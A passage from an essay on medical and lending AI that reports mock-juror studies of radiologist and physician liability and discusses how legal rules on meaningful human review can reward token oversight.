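Few malpractice cases over medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. In different versions, the AI recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor followed or rejected the advice.

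When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect doctors in the same way. Doctors were safest when they gave standard care that the AI had recommended.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case much closer to the head scans in Stockholm. They asked 1,334 American adults to consider a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They kept the radiologist's mistake the same and varied what they told participants about the AI.

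| What participants heard | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants did not judge the radiologist significantly more leniently when the AI made the same mistake, but they judged her much more harshly when it caught the problem, even though she had read the scan just as carefully. Telling participants how often the AI raises false alarms eliminated this added harshness in the brain bleed case but reduced it only slightly in the cancer case.

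In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, compared with about half when she had read it both before and after seeing the result. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect a doctor in court even if it does not make her more accurate, as it did not in the heart-sound trial.

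The percentages do not predict verdicts, because real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most claims also settle before trial. But lawyers and insurers base settlements partly on what they think a jury would do, and radiologists can suspect, without seeing the figures, that dismissing an alarm will look bad to a jury.

### What the rules reward

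An applicant's rights can depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Suppose a British lender refuses two applicants with the same low score. Software alone refuses the first, who then has the right to make representations, have a person intervene and contest the decision. A trained loan officer reviews the second file, agrees with the score and refuses. If the officer's involvement was meaningful, the second applicant has none of these special rights. Hiring the officer can therefore relieve the lender of a duty to hear objections, even if the officer does not make the decision more accurate.

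If the review was only a formality, the decision still counts as solely automated, and the lender has broken the law by withholding the safeguards. The lender is supposed to be able to show that it complied. But an applicant who sees only an officer's name on a letter cannot tell whether the officer spent ten minutes or two seconds on the file, and so has little reason to complain. This is the clearest legal example of Green's objection that human oversight can legitimise a flawed system.

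The same evidence can be used against the reviewer. To show that a radiologist's involvement was meaningful, a hospital would point to her training, her access to the images and her authority to override the program. After a missed bleed, the patient's lawyer could use those facts to argue that she should have caught it. If she had the authority but only 20 seconds per scan, the hospital has a weak case under the first law that her involvement was meaningful, and she may still face a claim under the second for missing the bleed. Her employer will often pay the compensation, but she may have to answer to a professional regulator.

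Fear of liability also pushes radiologists to follow up a program's alarms. Suppose a program raises 100 alarms and half of them are false. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an alarm leaves a logged warning that the patient's lawyer can find, while one who orders an unnecessary scan is unlikely to be sued. If she protects herself by following up every alarm, 50 patients have unnecessary tests, and she contributes nothing that the program could not have done alone.

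Legislators could tie the right to contest a decision to how much the AI influenced it, as SCHUFA partly does, instead of to the absence of a person. The lender would then have no legal reason to hire an officer just to sign decisions. Hospitals can act without a change in the law. Bernstein's participants judged the radiologist who missed the bleed far less harshly when they knew the program's false-alarm rate, so a hospital that measures the rate and keeps the figures gives its radiologists a defence when they reasonably override the program. A patient's lawyer could use the same figures against a hospital that saw them and did nothing.
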